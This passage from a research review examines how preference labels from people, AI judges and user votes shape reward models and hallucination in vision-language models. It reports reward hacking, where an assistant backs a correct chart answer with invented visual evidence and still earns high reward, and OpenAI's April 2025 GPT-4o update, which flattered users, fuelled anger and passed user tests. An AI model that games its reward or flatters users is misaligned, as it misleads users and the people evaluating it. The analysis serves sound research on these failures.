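More accurate reward models generally led to higher scores for the assistant, with a correlation of about 0.84 between overall accuracy and score, but the practical difference was small. LLaVA-Critic did worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench and still produced 70% of the improvement that the best reward models produced. This is possible because ordinary training data contains many pairs that are easier than the benchmark's. The MMHal-Bench score can also rise without the hallucination rate falling, as it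 did in the MM-RLHF experiment.

A smaller comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a less consistent link between a reward model's accuracy and how much its labels helped. Their assistant scored 2.93 on MMHal-Bench before DPO. After DPO, it scored 3.11 with labels from IXC-2.5-Reward, 3.04 with Skywork-VL-Reward and 3.18 with their own reward model. The three reward models were 62.5%, 80.0% and 91.3% accurate, respectively, on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. The most accurate one helped most, but Skywork-VL-Reward helped less than the much less accurate IXC-2.5-Reward. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so differences this small could easily be chance.

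Researchers can avoid the complications of training by having a reward model choose among finished answers. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4o, which had access to the images, then graded the chosen answers on MMHal-Bench.

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on its own dataset (%) | Accuracy on the other two (%) | MMHal-Bench score | Score with the text-only weighting |
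|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | – | 3.26 | – |
| POVID | 100.0 | 53.9 | 3.43 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 71.3 | 3.55 | 3.61 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 79.3 | 3.70 | 3.74 |

The reward model with perfect accuracy on its own dataset was the least useful. The scores rose with accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, although three models are too few to establish a rule. Selection with the standard RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the version with text-only weighting raised it to 44.5.

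Studies of other tasks disagree about how well benchmarks predict results. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.981 between reward-model accuracy and success on 100 web-browsing tasks. But the five models it compared ranged from the small Phi-3.5-vision to GPT-4o, and almost any sensible test would predict success across such a wide range of ability. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a text-only comparison of eight reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. The assistants trained with them by reinforcement learning scored only between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest score.

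A reward model's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well it judges or reduces hallucinations. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models without human labels that tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. A later version scored lower on every reward benchmark, yet reduced the CHAIR hallucination rate by 5.1 points when used to select captions. Its training on errors from the model whose captions it judged may have helped more than a broad ability to rank other models' answers.

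A benchmark's fixed answers can't show how an assistant will change during training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers a chart question correctly but supports the answer with invented visual evidence, and still earns a high reward. To catch this, developers would need to keep collecting the assistant's new answers and have people check both the conclusions and the visual details against the image.

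## When models replace human annotators

Having people check every new answer is slow and expensive, so many preference datasets for VLMs now rely on AI feedback. In some, a model judges existing answers as an annotator would. In others, a model writes a worse version of a good answer, and the original is automatically labeled as the better one. Both approaches avoid some human mistakes but introduce new ones.

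### Ranking whole answers

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) used GPT-4V as the annotator. The researchers collected answers to 82,400 questions from a pool of 12 VLMs, usually four per question. GPT-4V saw the image and all the answers in one prompt and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was labelled as preferred. The ratings cost about $0.004 per question, or roughly $330 in total, while each human comparison for LLaVA-RLHF had cost $0.30.

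To check the ratings, volunteers compared 200 pairs under the same guidelines. GPT-4V agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V agreed with the volunteers 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69% of the time. An earlier paper from the same project, *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reported 83.1% agreement on 100 pairs, but samples this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

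GPT-4V agrees with human annotators as often as they agree with each other, but this doesn't prove that it is equally accurate. If every pair has one right label and all mistakes are independent, 76% agreement means that each person and GPT-4V are right about 86% of the time. However, a bias that annotators share, whether they are people or models, can also raise agreement. A preference for long answers is one example.

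The three ratings may also not be fully independent. Faithfulness scores had nearly the same distribution as helpfulness scores, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4V's judgement of helpfulness influenced its judgement of faithfulness. Averaging the ratings can also hide a visual error. If two answers have the same ethics score, one rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats one rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for faithfulness.

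GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote answers. It gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the second-highest model. It was probably the strongest of the 12, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own detailed style.

Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these labels with DPO produced Silkie. The model's score rose from 45.7 to 49.9 on MM-Vet and from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, although its MMHal-Bench answers became slightly longer. Two control experiments tested whether simpler labels would have worked as well. The table includes scores on the perception part of MME, a broad test of VLM abilities.

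| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer always preferred | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always preferred | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond length and authorship, even if both also influenced them.

Li, Xie and colleagues also compared 1,400 of their GPT-4V-labelled pairs with RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections. The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered MM-Vet scores, while the GPT-4V labels raised MM-Vet scores and left hallucination about the same. They conclude that AI feedback gives broader improvements, but the two datasets also differ in their questions, answers and type of label. The small sample may also have disadvantaged VLFeedback. In a separate test, the model hardly improved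 until training used more than 20% of the dataset, and 1,400 questions are less than 2% of it.

Less hallucination after training doesn't prove that the preference labels reflected the image. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) ranked VLM answers about computer-generated images with ArmoRM, a reward model that reads only text. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 9,000 preference pairs from these rankings lowered its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 51% to 25%. ArmoRM couldn't check the answers against the images, so the improvement may have come from the newer VLMs that wrote the answers, or from a preference for precise, less speculative wording.

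The trained model also seems to have become cautious. It scored 87.6% accuracy and 97.8% precision on POPE. If both figures cover the same questions, it said "yes" for only about 77% of the objects that were present.

### Checking one claim at a time

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simplified the judge's task to answering yes-or-no questions. The model under training answers each prompt several times with the same settings, so the answers have a similar style. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM answers these questions, and an answer loses one point each time the VLM gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the chosen one.

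This score counts only mistakes, so an answer with two accurate claims and no mistakes beats one with nine accurate claims and one mistake. Training on these labels could teach a model to say less. To limit this, the researchers dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

One experiment compared labelling methods by how often people agreed with the labels and how much LLaVA-1.5-7B improved after training on them.

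| Labelling method | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| Open VLM, whole answers | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Smaller open VLM, separate claims | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4V ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |
| Open VLM, separate claims | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |

Training on the open VLM's labels did almost nothing when the VLM judged whole answers, but it reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object by more than half when the VLM judged separate claims. Agreement with people didn't fully predict how much the labels helped. GPT-4V's ratings matched people's judgements slightly more often than the smaller open VLM's claim checks did, but training on them reduced hallucination less. Three of the four agreement percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the agreement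 tests may have been small.

GPT-4V's 92.3% is much higher than the 76% from VLFeedback's own test, possibly because people in that test judged overall quality, which leaves more room for disagreement than trustworthiness does.

The source of the answers also affected hallucination. In another experiment, the Object HalBench hallucination rate was 10.1% when the answers were sampled from one model under the same conditions and 25.7% without this control. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections gave 28.5%. Comparing only the finished datasets would overstate the benefit of machine labels, because part of the improvement came from better-matched answers.

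After the full training process, people found hallucinations in 44.5% of LLaVA's answers, down from 67.1%. Its general abilities changed little on some tests, such as MM-Vet, where Lu and colleagues report a score of 30.1, compared with 30.5 before training. Its F1 fell from 85.9 to 78.9 on POPE but rose from 77.7 to 84.5 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. POPE's F1 is calculated for "yes" answers and AMBER's for "no" answers, so the model probably became more inclined to say "no".

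A judge that hallucinates can pass its errors on to the model being trained. In the same human evaluation, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own answers contained a hallucination. If GPT-4V tends to imagine benches in parks, it may also accept imagined benches in other models' answers. Lu and colleagues argue that any fixed judge is limited, because the trained model eventually becomes about as capable as the judge, which then misses the model's remaining minor errors.

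A model trained on another model's labels can end up hallucinating less than the model that labelled its answers. On Object HalBench, the trained LLaVA had a hallucination rate of 10.5%, while the much larger VLM that labelled its answers had a rate of 12.6%. Yu and colleagues also had OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter VLM, label its own answers. Its Object HalBench rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and the share of its answers in which people found hallucinations fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Answering a question about one object, such as "Is there a bench?", is apparently easier than describing a whole scene without inventing objects. Labelling its own answers still wouldn't help with an object that the model gets wrong in both tasks.

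### Inserting errors into good answers

Researchers can add errors to answers instead of asking a judge to find them. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which uses existing answers to questions about images as the preferred answers. GPT-4V inserts plausible hallucinations into these answers to create one kind of rejected answer. The model being trained generates a second kind when noise obscures the image.

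*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss that combines them. Write $\rho(y,I)$ for $\log[\pi_\theta(y|I,x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|I,x)]$, the log-ratio from the DPO loss. For each pair, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\rho(y_w,I) - \beta_1\,\rho(y_l^{t},I) - \beta_2\,\rho(y_l^{n},I^{n})\big)$$

Here $y_l^t$ is the answer with inserted errors, $y_l^n$ is the answer to the noisy image $I^n$, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weight the terms. The last term discourages the model from guessing likely answers when the image is noisy.

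Zhou and colleagues report less hallucination and better performance on standard benchmarks, but later results are less consistent. In Lu and colleagues' results, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.0% to 33.6%. Yu and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 54.5% to 48.1%, and no improvement in their human evaluation (67.1% before and 67.8% after). Li, Xie and colleagues measured a small gain on MM-Vet, from 30.5 to 31.8, and a loss on MME's perception tasks, from 1510.7 to 1423.9.

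POVID's labels are probably right most of the time, because the answer with extra errors should be worse. Their typical weakness is that a model can often detect the inserted text without the image, as the text-only reward model described earlier almost always did.

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to all pairs made by editing text, including human corrections. They argue that the two answers in such a pair depend on the image to a similar degree, so their effects on the parts of the model that process vision largely cancel out. They instead have the model answer once with an enlarged view of the relevant region of the image and once with that region partly erased, and they treat the first answer as the preferred one.

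The argument is partly heuristic. Some cancellation is also desirable because it concentrates training on the words that differ. Whether the model then learns to use the image depends on whether it could have predicted the right words from the text alone.

### Edits that keep length and style fixed

In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tried to remove clues from the text by making smaller edits. They took good answers from LLaVA's instruction data and had GPT-4o change only the part relevant to the question. For a picture of four planes, GPT-4o changed the number to six in the rejected answer and left the rest the same. It worked from the text alone, with separate instructions for tasks such as colour, counting and position. Making 30,000 pairs cost about $300.

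The researchers found that turning one answer in a pair into the other took an average of 6 word changes in VaPR, 30 in POVID and 62 in RLAIF-V. The answers' lengths differed by an average of 3, 16 and 15 tokens respectively. The rejected answer was longer in 76% of POVID's pairs, so a model could learn to match many of that dataset's labels by preferring the shorter answer.

The figures for RLAIF-V are less worrying than they look, because they mostly reflect ordinary variation in wording, which averages out over many pairs. Two answers sampled from one model can use very different words without either having a recognisable style. The chosen answer in RLAIF-V is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the rejected one, and the differences in length almost cancel on average.

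Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked each of 500 VaPR pairs and found that 97% of the rejected answers were wrong in the intended way. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.86. They knew which answer was meant to be wrong, so the check tests the edits, and the kappa isn't comparable with agreement on unlabelled pairs.

To compare the datasets more fairly, the researchers trained the same models for the same number of steps on 10,000 VaPR pairs, POVID's 17,000 pairs, and pairs made with SIMA. In SIMA, the model being trained answers each question twice and judges which answer is better.

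| Training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B: LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B: POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B: NaturalBench | Qwen2-VL-7B: LLaVA-Bench | Qwen2-VL-7B: POPE | Qwen2-VL-7B: NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 85.9 | 12.7 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| SIMA | 68.5 | 85.2 | 12.9 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 30.5 |
| POVID | 67.2 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 31.1 |
| VaPR | 74.4 | 85.2 | 14.0 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 32.0 |

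VaPR did best on LLaVA-Bench and on NaturalBench, which pairs similar images that have different answers to the same questions. The training records suggest why. With POVID, the model soon preferred the right answer in nearly every training pair, as it would if the text contained easy clues. With VaPR, that share rose more slowly and never reached 100%. With SIMA, it stayed near 50%, and about a fifth of the pairs contained two identical answers. POVID's questions also differ from VaPR's, so style and length may not explain the whole gap.

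Another control suggests that models benefit from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on only VaPR's preferred answers lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's LLaVA-Bench score from 92.5 to 79.6, while DPO on the full set of pairs raised it from 92.5 to 96.2.

The average gain over ten benchmarks was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the newest models benefited least. There is less evidence on hallucination. Only POPE was designed to measure object hallucination, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on it fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.4. None of the ten benchmarks measures how many objects a model invents in long descriptions.

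VaPR also reduced the models' tendency to answer "yes". Before training, the models answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench. Afterwards they answered "no" more often than "yes", which is also a bias, and it was strongest in the 13B LLaVA. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception, but it could also come from their training data, in which "yes" and "no" were equally common among the preferred answers to such questions. The change isn't only a habit of answering "no", because scores also improved on NaturalBench, where each question has a different answer for each of its two images.

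Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B as the editor gave 99% of the performance on a smaller set of pairs. Qwen3-32B sometimes changed one detail but left related ones unchanged, mostly in captions and abstract reasoning, so the researchers removed those two categories from the test.

Even a careful edit can leave a clue in the text about which response is the rejected one. One VaPR example changes a white living room to a turquoise one, with turquoise furniture. A model could reject this without the picture, because white living rooms are more common. For colours and counts, the researchers banned the most frequent replacements, which adds variety but may push GPT-4o towards unusual ones. Real hallucinations tend to be plausible, so learning to reject turquoise rooms may not do much to stop a model from adding a nonexistent bench to a park. Training a reward model on VaPR without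 the images would show how strong these clues are.

### A reward model without preference labels

In the October 2026 paper mentioned earlier, Li, Fan and colleagues replaced both annotators and model judges with simple text edits. They changed a colour, number, size or position in captions of web images, for example replacing "a red fence" with "a blue fence". Other edits joined the start of one caption to the end of another, rearranged sentences or substituted the caption of a different image. A single processor core can make 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

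The reward model is an existing VLM, Qwen3-VL, with all its parameters frozen. For each caption, the researchers take the VLM's internal features at a layer some way below the top and average them over the words. They then train one set of weights, $w$, to turn that average into a score. The smallest version has only 2,048 trained weights. The method still needs some human labels, because the researchers used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer.

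The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above GPT-4o's 65.8%. Its accuracy was 81.0% on hallucination pairs but only 47.5% on general questions, slightly worse than guessing. Training on caption edits evidently helps a model notice wrong details but doesn't teach it what people want from an answer.

To see how the choice of edits affects the reward, the researchers ranked the pairs by how much the edit lowered the caption's match with the image according to CLIP. They trained one reward model on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the large-drop model scored 60.3% and the small-drop model 59.7%. The large-drop model scored higher on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, 78.4% to 72.0%, but lower on reasoning, 56.8% to 63.4%.

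The mathematics of a frozen model explains how this can happen. Let $d$ be the difference between the features of the true and the edited caption. For a simplified version of the training objective, with $\lambda$ as the penalty on large weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\;d\big]$$

The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, with pairs that the reward model still gets wrong counting more. Edits that CLIP detects produce different values of $d$ from edits it doesn't detect, and so lead to different weights. A benchmark measures only how many of its own pairs a reward model orders correctly, so two sets of weights can have the same score on one benchmark but rank other pairs differently.

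The second group included more than subtle errors. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and the captions averaged 150 words, so in 43% of all pairs the edit came after the cutoff. Some of the difference between the reward models may therefore come from where the errors occurred in the captions.

The researchers trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images, and the results show why they preferred small edits. The model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and chose captions with more hallucinations than random selection did. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help it choose between two model-written answers. Training on small edits didn't remove every shortcut, though. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to favour shorter answers and the 8-billion-parameter version longer ones, although both were trained on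 the same kinds of edit.

Both kinds of reward model learned from errors that the assistant hadn't made. In the next experiment, Qwen3-VL wrote 16 answers to each question. Automatic checks compared its captions with the known objects and its other answers with the correct ones. The researchers retrained the reward model on 3,462 pairs of these answers, one better and one worse in each pair, then used it to select captions.

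| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|
| Model's single most likely caption | 37.1 |
| Best of 16, reward model trained on edits | 39.7 |
| Best of 16, retrained reward model | 32.1 |
| Best of 16, perfect selection | 7.7 |

The retrained version reduced the rate by 5.1 points, but its VL-RewardBench accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The paper's abstract says the retrained version scored lower on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results show it scoring slightly higher than the earlier version on one reasoning test (53.9% versus 53.3%). CHAIR both supplied the caption labels and measured the caption improvement, so the reward model may have learned only to avoid the objects CHAIR counts. The test didn't measure whether the selected captions left out more of the scene.

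Li, Fan and colleagues also trained the assistant itself with DPO and included a control that many studies lack, pairs with randomly chosen winners. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with labels from the automatic checks and to 41.2% with random labels, so the drop on this measure is not evidence that the checked labels helped. The share of object mentions that were invented showed a clearer difference, falling from 8.3% to 7.3% with checked labels and only to 8.2% with random ones.

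### Choosing between people and models

Machine labels make the most sense for claims that have a definite answer. A model can check whether a clock reads 11:20 in thousands of images without fatigue, and cheaply enough to check new answers throughout training. Human annotators would struggle to do this, and they also miss errors, as the crowdworkers in the earlier text experiment did.

A model's judgements can still depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers, which may have inflated R1-Reward's original results. VLFeedback is exposed to this problem because GPT-4V saw all the answers together, whereas RLAIF-V checks each claim separately. The wording of the instructions can also affect judgements, as it did in the audit of HSA-DPO's pairs. If a judge always prefers hedged answers, the assistant learns that bias more easily because the bias is consistent.

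The case for human annotators is stronger when the difference between two responses is hard to see. Some of GPT-4V's disagreements with annotators in VLFeedback came from misreading the image, and an assistant built on similar technology is likely to misread the same details. A person who looks closely makes different mistakes. People are also needed to judge what users want, such as whether a full description with one small error is better than a short, accurate one. A single model gives one answer to that question, so its labels don't show the disagreement that labels from several people would.

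There is limited direct evidence on whether human or model labels train a better assistant. MM-RLHF's human rankings gave slightly better results than its reward model's labels, but the labelled answers also differed. In the text-only RLTHF study, which used the same answers for both, the original human labels worked only slightly better than GPT-4o's. The labelling experiment in *RLAIF-V* is more relevant to hallucination, but it used only models as annotators, and those models are now old.

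A better test would have trained annotators and a current model label the same pairs of images and answers, then train one assistant on each set of labels and a third on random labels. The pairs that the annotators and the model label differently would be the most informative. Carefully rechecking those images could show which label was right, and whether the model's mistakes cluster around the plausible objects that assistants most often hallucinate.

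## Evidence from deployed assistants and user votes

The annotators in most of these studies had instructions about what to look for. People who use an assistant for their own purposes have no such instructions, but their choices still affect which models rank highest and sometimes how developers train them. Public voting sites record many of these choices. OpenAI has also described an update in which user feedback probably helped make its assistant worse.

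### How the votes work

*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) set up a site where a user uploads an image, asks a question and sees answers from two VLMs side by side. The user can vote for either answer, a tie or "both bad", and then learns which models wrote them. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected similar votes on Chatbot Arena, a free site for comparing assistants that now operates as Arena. The outcomes come from *WildVision* and the supplement to *VisionArena* (2025).

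| Vote | WildVision | VisionArena |
|---|---|---|
| Left answer better | 2,932 (36%) | 9,513 (32%) |
| Right answer better | 2,839 (35%) | 9,489 (32%) |
| Tie | 979 (12%) | 5,202 (17%) |
| Both bad | 1,326 (16%) | 5,796 (19%) |

More than a quarter of the WildVision votes and more than a third of the VisionArena votes had no winner. Lu and colleagues classify 1,440 of the WildVision votes as non-anonymous, so the users who cast them presumably knew which models they were comparing.

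Both projects use the Bradley-Terry formula to score models, not individual answers. The formula requires a winner, so Lu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. A win or a loss can't show that both answers were wrong. In an example from Chou and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were asked which line on a transit map connects two stations. They named three different lines, all wrong. If a user had to choose between two of those answers, the label would favor a wrong answer.

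Some newer votes do require a choice. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons since March 2026. It counts only votes for one answer or the other, so these votes can't record that both answers were bad.

### Length, formatting and other influences

To measure how style affects votes, Chou and colleagues add a term to the formula:

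$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the same adjustment for text chats in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

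Length had the largest effect on user votes in VisionArena. Its coefficient was 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework questions, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.46 for captions. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the paper's normalised scale wins 57% of votes overall, 55% for homework and 61% for captions. Headers and lists made almost no difference. On WildVision, Lu and colleagues found a slight preference for longer answers, which nearly disappeared when both answers were long.

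Users also preferred answers with more named entities, such as people and places. This effect was strongest when users asked the model to identify something (0.25, compared with 0.13 overall). The software that counts these names doesn't check them against the picture, so it counts wrong names too.

When Chou and colleagues adjusted for answer length and formatting, InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose. InternVL2 and Reka Flash wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers may train models to produce long or nicely formatted answers because users vote for them.

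Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that their analysis is observational and that longer answers can be better, as when a model explains its reasoning. Adjusting for length may therefore remove some of the credit for a better answer. The adjustment also changes only the models' scores, not the votes, so developers who train on the votes still get the original labels unless they correct them separately, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did with votes from WildVision.

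Style can matter even more when models are closely matched. On 13 March 2026, the vision leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 102 models and 694,202 votes, and its top ten models were within 43 points of one another. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the 2024 length coefficient of 0.27 corresponds to about 47 points. If that coefficient still applies, one unit of extra length could outweigh the gap between first and tenth place. Arena has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

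The chats that Arena turned into comparisons introduced two more biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, though it had no clear advantage in the older votes in the table. They also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now includes a term for each bias when it calculates the vision scores. It also removes many duplicate prompts and the votes of users whose choices look arbitrary. None of these corrections uses the picture, so they can't detect whether the winning answer described something that isn't in it.

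### Votes and visual accuracy

Both projects compared users' votes with experts' judgements. In a sample of 100 VisionArena comparisons, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were excluded, and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between users and two experts on 100 samples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59.

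Chou and colleagues' experts voted for the answer they preferred, so this agreement shows that they shared users' tastes, not that the winning answers were accurate. The same problem affects a larger test, in which four experts judged 516 VisionArena comparisons and their ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.87 with the users' ranking. Combining many votes doesn't remove a bias that users and experts share. Chou and colleagues stress that the votes measure preference, not factual accuracy.

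Both teams provide indirect evidence, but neither reports checking the winning answers claim by claim against the images. Lu and colleagues compared their ranking of models by user votes with the rankings from several benchmarks. Their own WildVision-Bench, which uses questions from the site, matched most closely, followed by MM-Vet, MMMU and MMStar. HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, matched less well. This is weak evidence that preference and accuracy conflict, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the other skills they test.

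An experiment by Chou and colleagues shows more directly that preference and accuracy can diverge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 conversations between Arena users and leading models. The table compares this model with a version trained on 100,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and with Meta's instruction-tuned version, which was trained on more than 3 million samples. WildVision-Bench estimates user preference by having GPT-4o compare a model's answers with those of Claude 3 Sonnet.

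| Fine-tuning data | WildVision-Bench | HallusionBench accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA instruction data | 10.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Arena conversations | 56.9 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Meta's own data | 47.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |

The model trained on Arena conversations beat the LLaVA version on all three tests. Compared with Meta's version, it scored almost 10 points higher on estimated preference but 3.4 points lower on HallusionBench, so a model can gain on a preference test while doing worse on a hallucination test. This result doesn't show that votes cause hallucination, because the training imitated the leading models' answers and did not use votes.

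The "both bad" votes are also hard to interpret. Users chose this option for 11% of comparisons that asked for captions, but 31% of those about homework and 29% of those about coding. Chou and colleagues suspect the rate is low for captions because VLMs usually describe the main content correctly, so users decide between captions on style. The rate could also be low because users overlook false details in long captions, whereas they notice when code doesn't run.

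Users who ask a question because they don't know the answer sometimes can't recognise a wrong one. Lu and colleagues describe a user who asked GPT-4V to name a cartoon character wearing sunglasses. The model named a fox from the film *Zootopia*, an answer Lu and colleagues classify as a hallucination. Someone who didn't know the character might have found that answer convincing.

Users also choose their own questions, so the votes aren't a random sample of how people use VLMs. Chou and colleagues believe most of their users work in scientific or technical fields, and they warn that medical questions and help for people with visual impairments are under-represented. Captions, humour and creative writing are more common in comparisons than in ordinary chats with one model, where homework, coding and diagrams are more common. The votes therefore over-represent the tasks on which length matters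 most.

User votes also cover few long conversations, since 86% of VisionArena comparisons had only one exchange. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* found that models hallucinated more in long contexts and repeated their earlier mistakes, which a vote on a first answer can't capture.

Researchers could test this directly by having trained annotators check every claim in both answers for a sample of the public votes, without telling them which answer won. This would show how often users chose the less accurate answer. To test whether length affected those choices, researchers could show randomly chosen users either the original winning answer or a shorter version with the same errors.

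### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user feedback directly affected a deployed assistant when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changed the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the assistant used memory and recent data.

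OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, if a flattering answer starts one point behind an honest one and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4, any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 ahead, but all three put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead. The real figures are unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals.

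OpenAI's account therefore doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, which would be the clearest way to separate the effects of the changes.

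The tests before the launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the assistant. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, partly because users had liked it. If users reward flattery during both training and testing, a flattering model will tend to pass the tests.

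The failure was not specific to images, and neither post mentions images or reports a change in visual hallucination. A visual equivalent would be an assistant that accepts a user's false belief about a picture. *Contextualized Evaluation* gives the example of a user asking what the man is using to eat the cake when there is no man in the picture. A sycophantic answer would name a fork. The models in that study did particularly poorly on such questions, but the study didn't test whether user feedback had made the models worse at answering them.

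According to OpenAI's account, the company used hallucination tests mainly to track progress before this incident, not to block launches. Afterwards, it committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and user tests looked good. For the first stage of post-training, it uses ideal answers written by people or existing models. OpenAI doesn't describe who judges answers, how often those judges agree or whether they check claims against images. Without these details, outsiders can't trace a change in a deployed model's hallucination rate to the quality of its labels.

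### Separating helpfulness from accuracy

Votes for the better answer and thumbs-up ratings both combine helpfulness and visual accuracy in a single judgment. Developers can collect a separate score for each, but they still need a rule for choosing the preferred answer. Suppose annotators score two pairs of captions out of 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. In the first pair, a detailed caption with an invented bench gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for helpfulness, while a short, accurate one gets 10 and 4. In the second, a detailed caption with a slightly wrong shade of blue gets 9 and 9, while "a photo of a woman" gets 10 and 2.

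| Rule | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average score | Invented bench | Wrong shade |
| Higher accuracy, with helpfulness as a tie-breaker | Short accurate caption | "A photo of a woman" |
| Higher accuracy, unless the scores are within one point, then higher helpfulness | Short accurate caption | Wrong shade |

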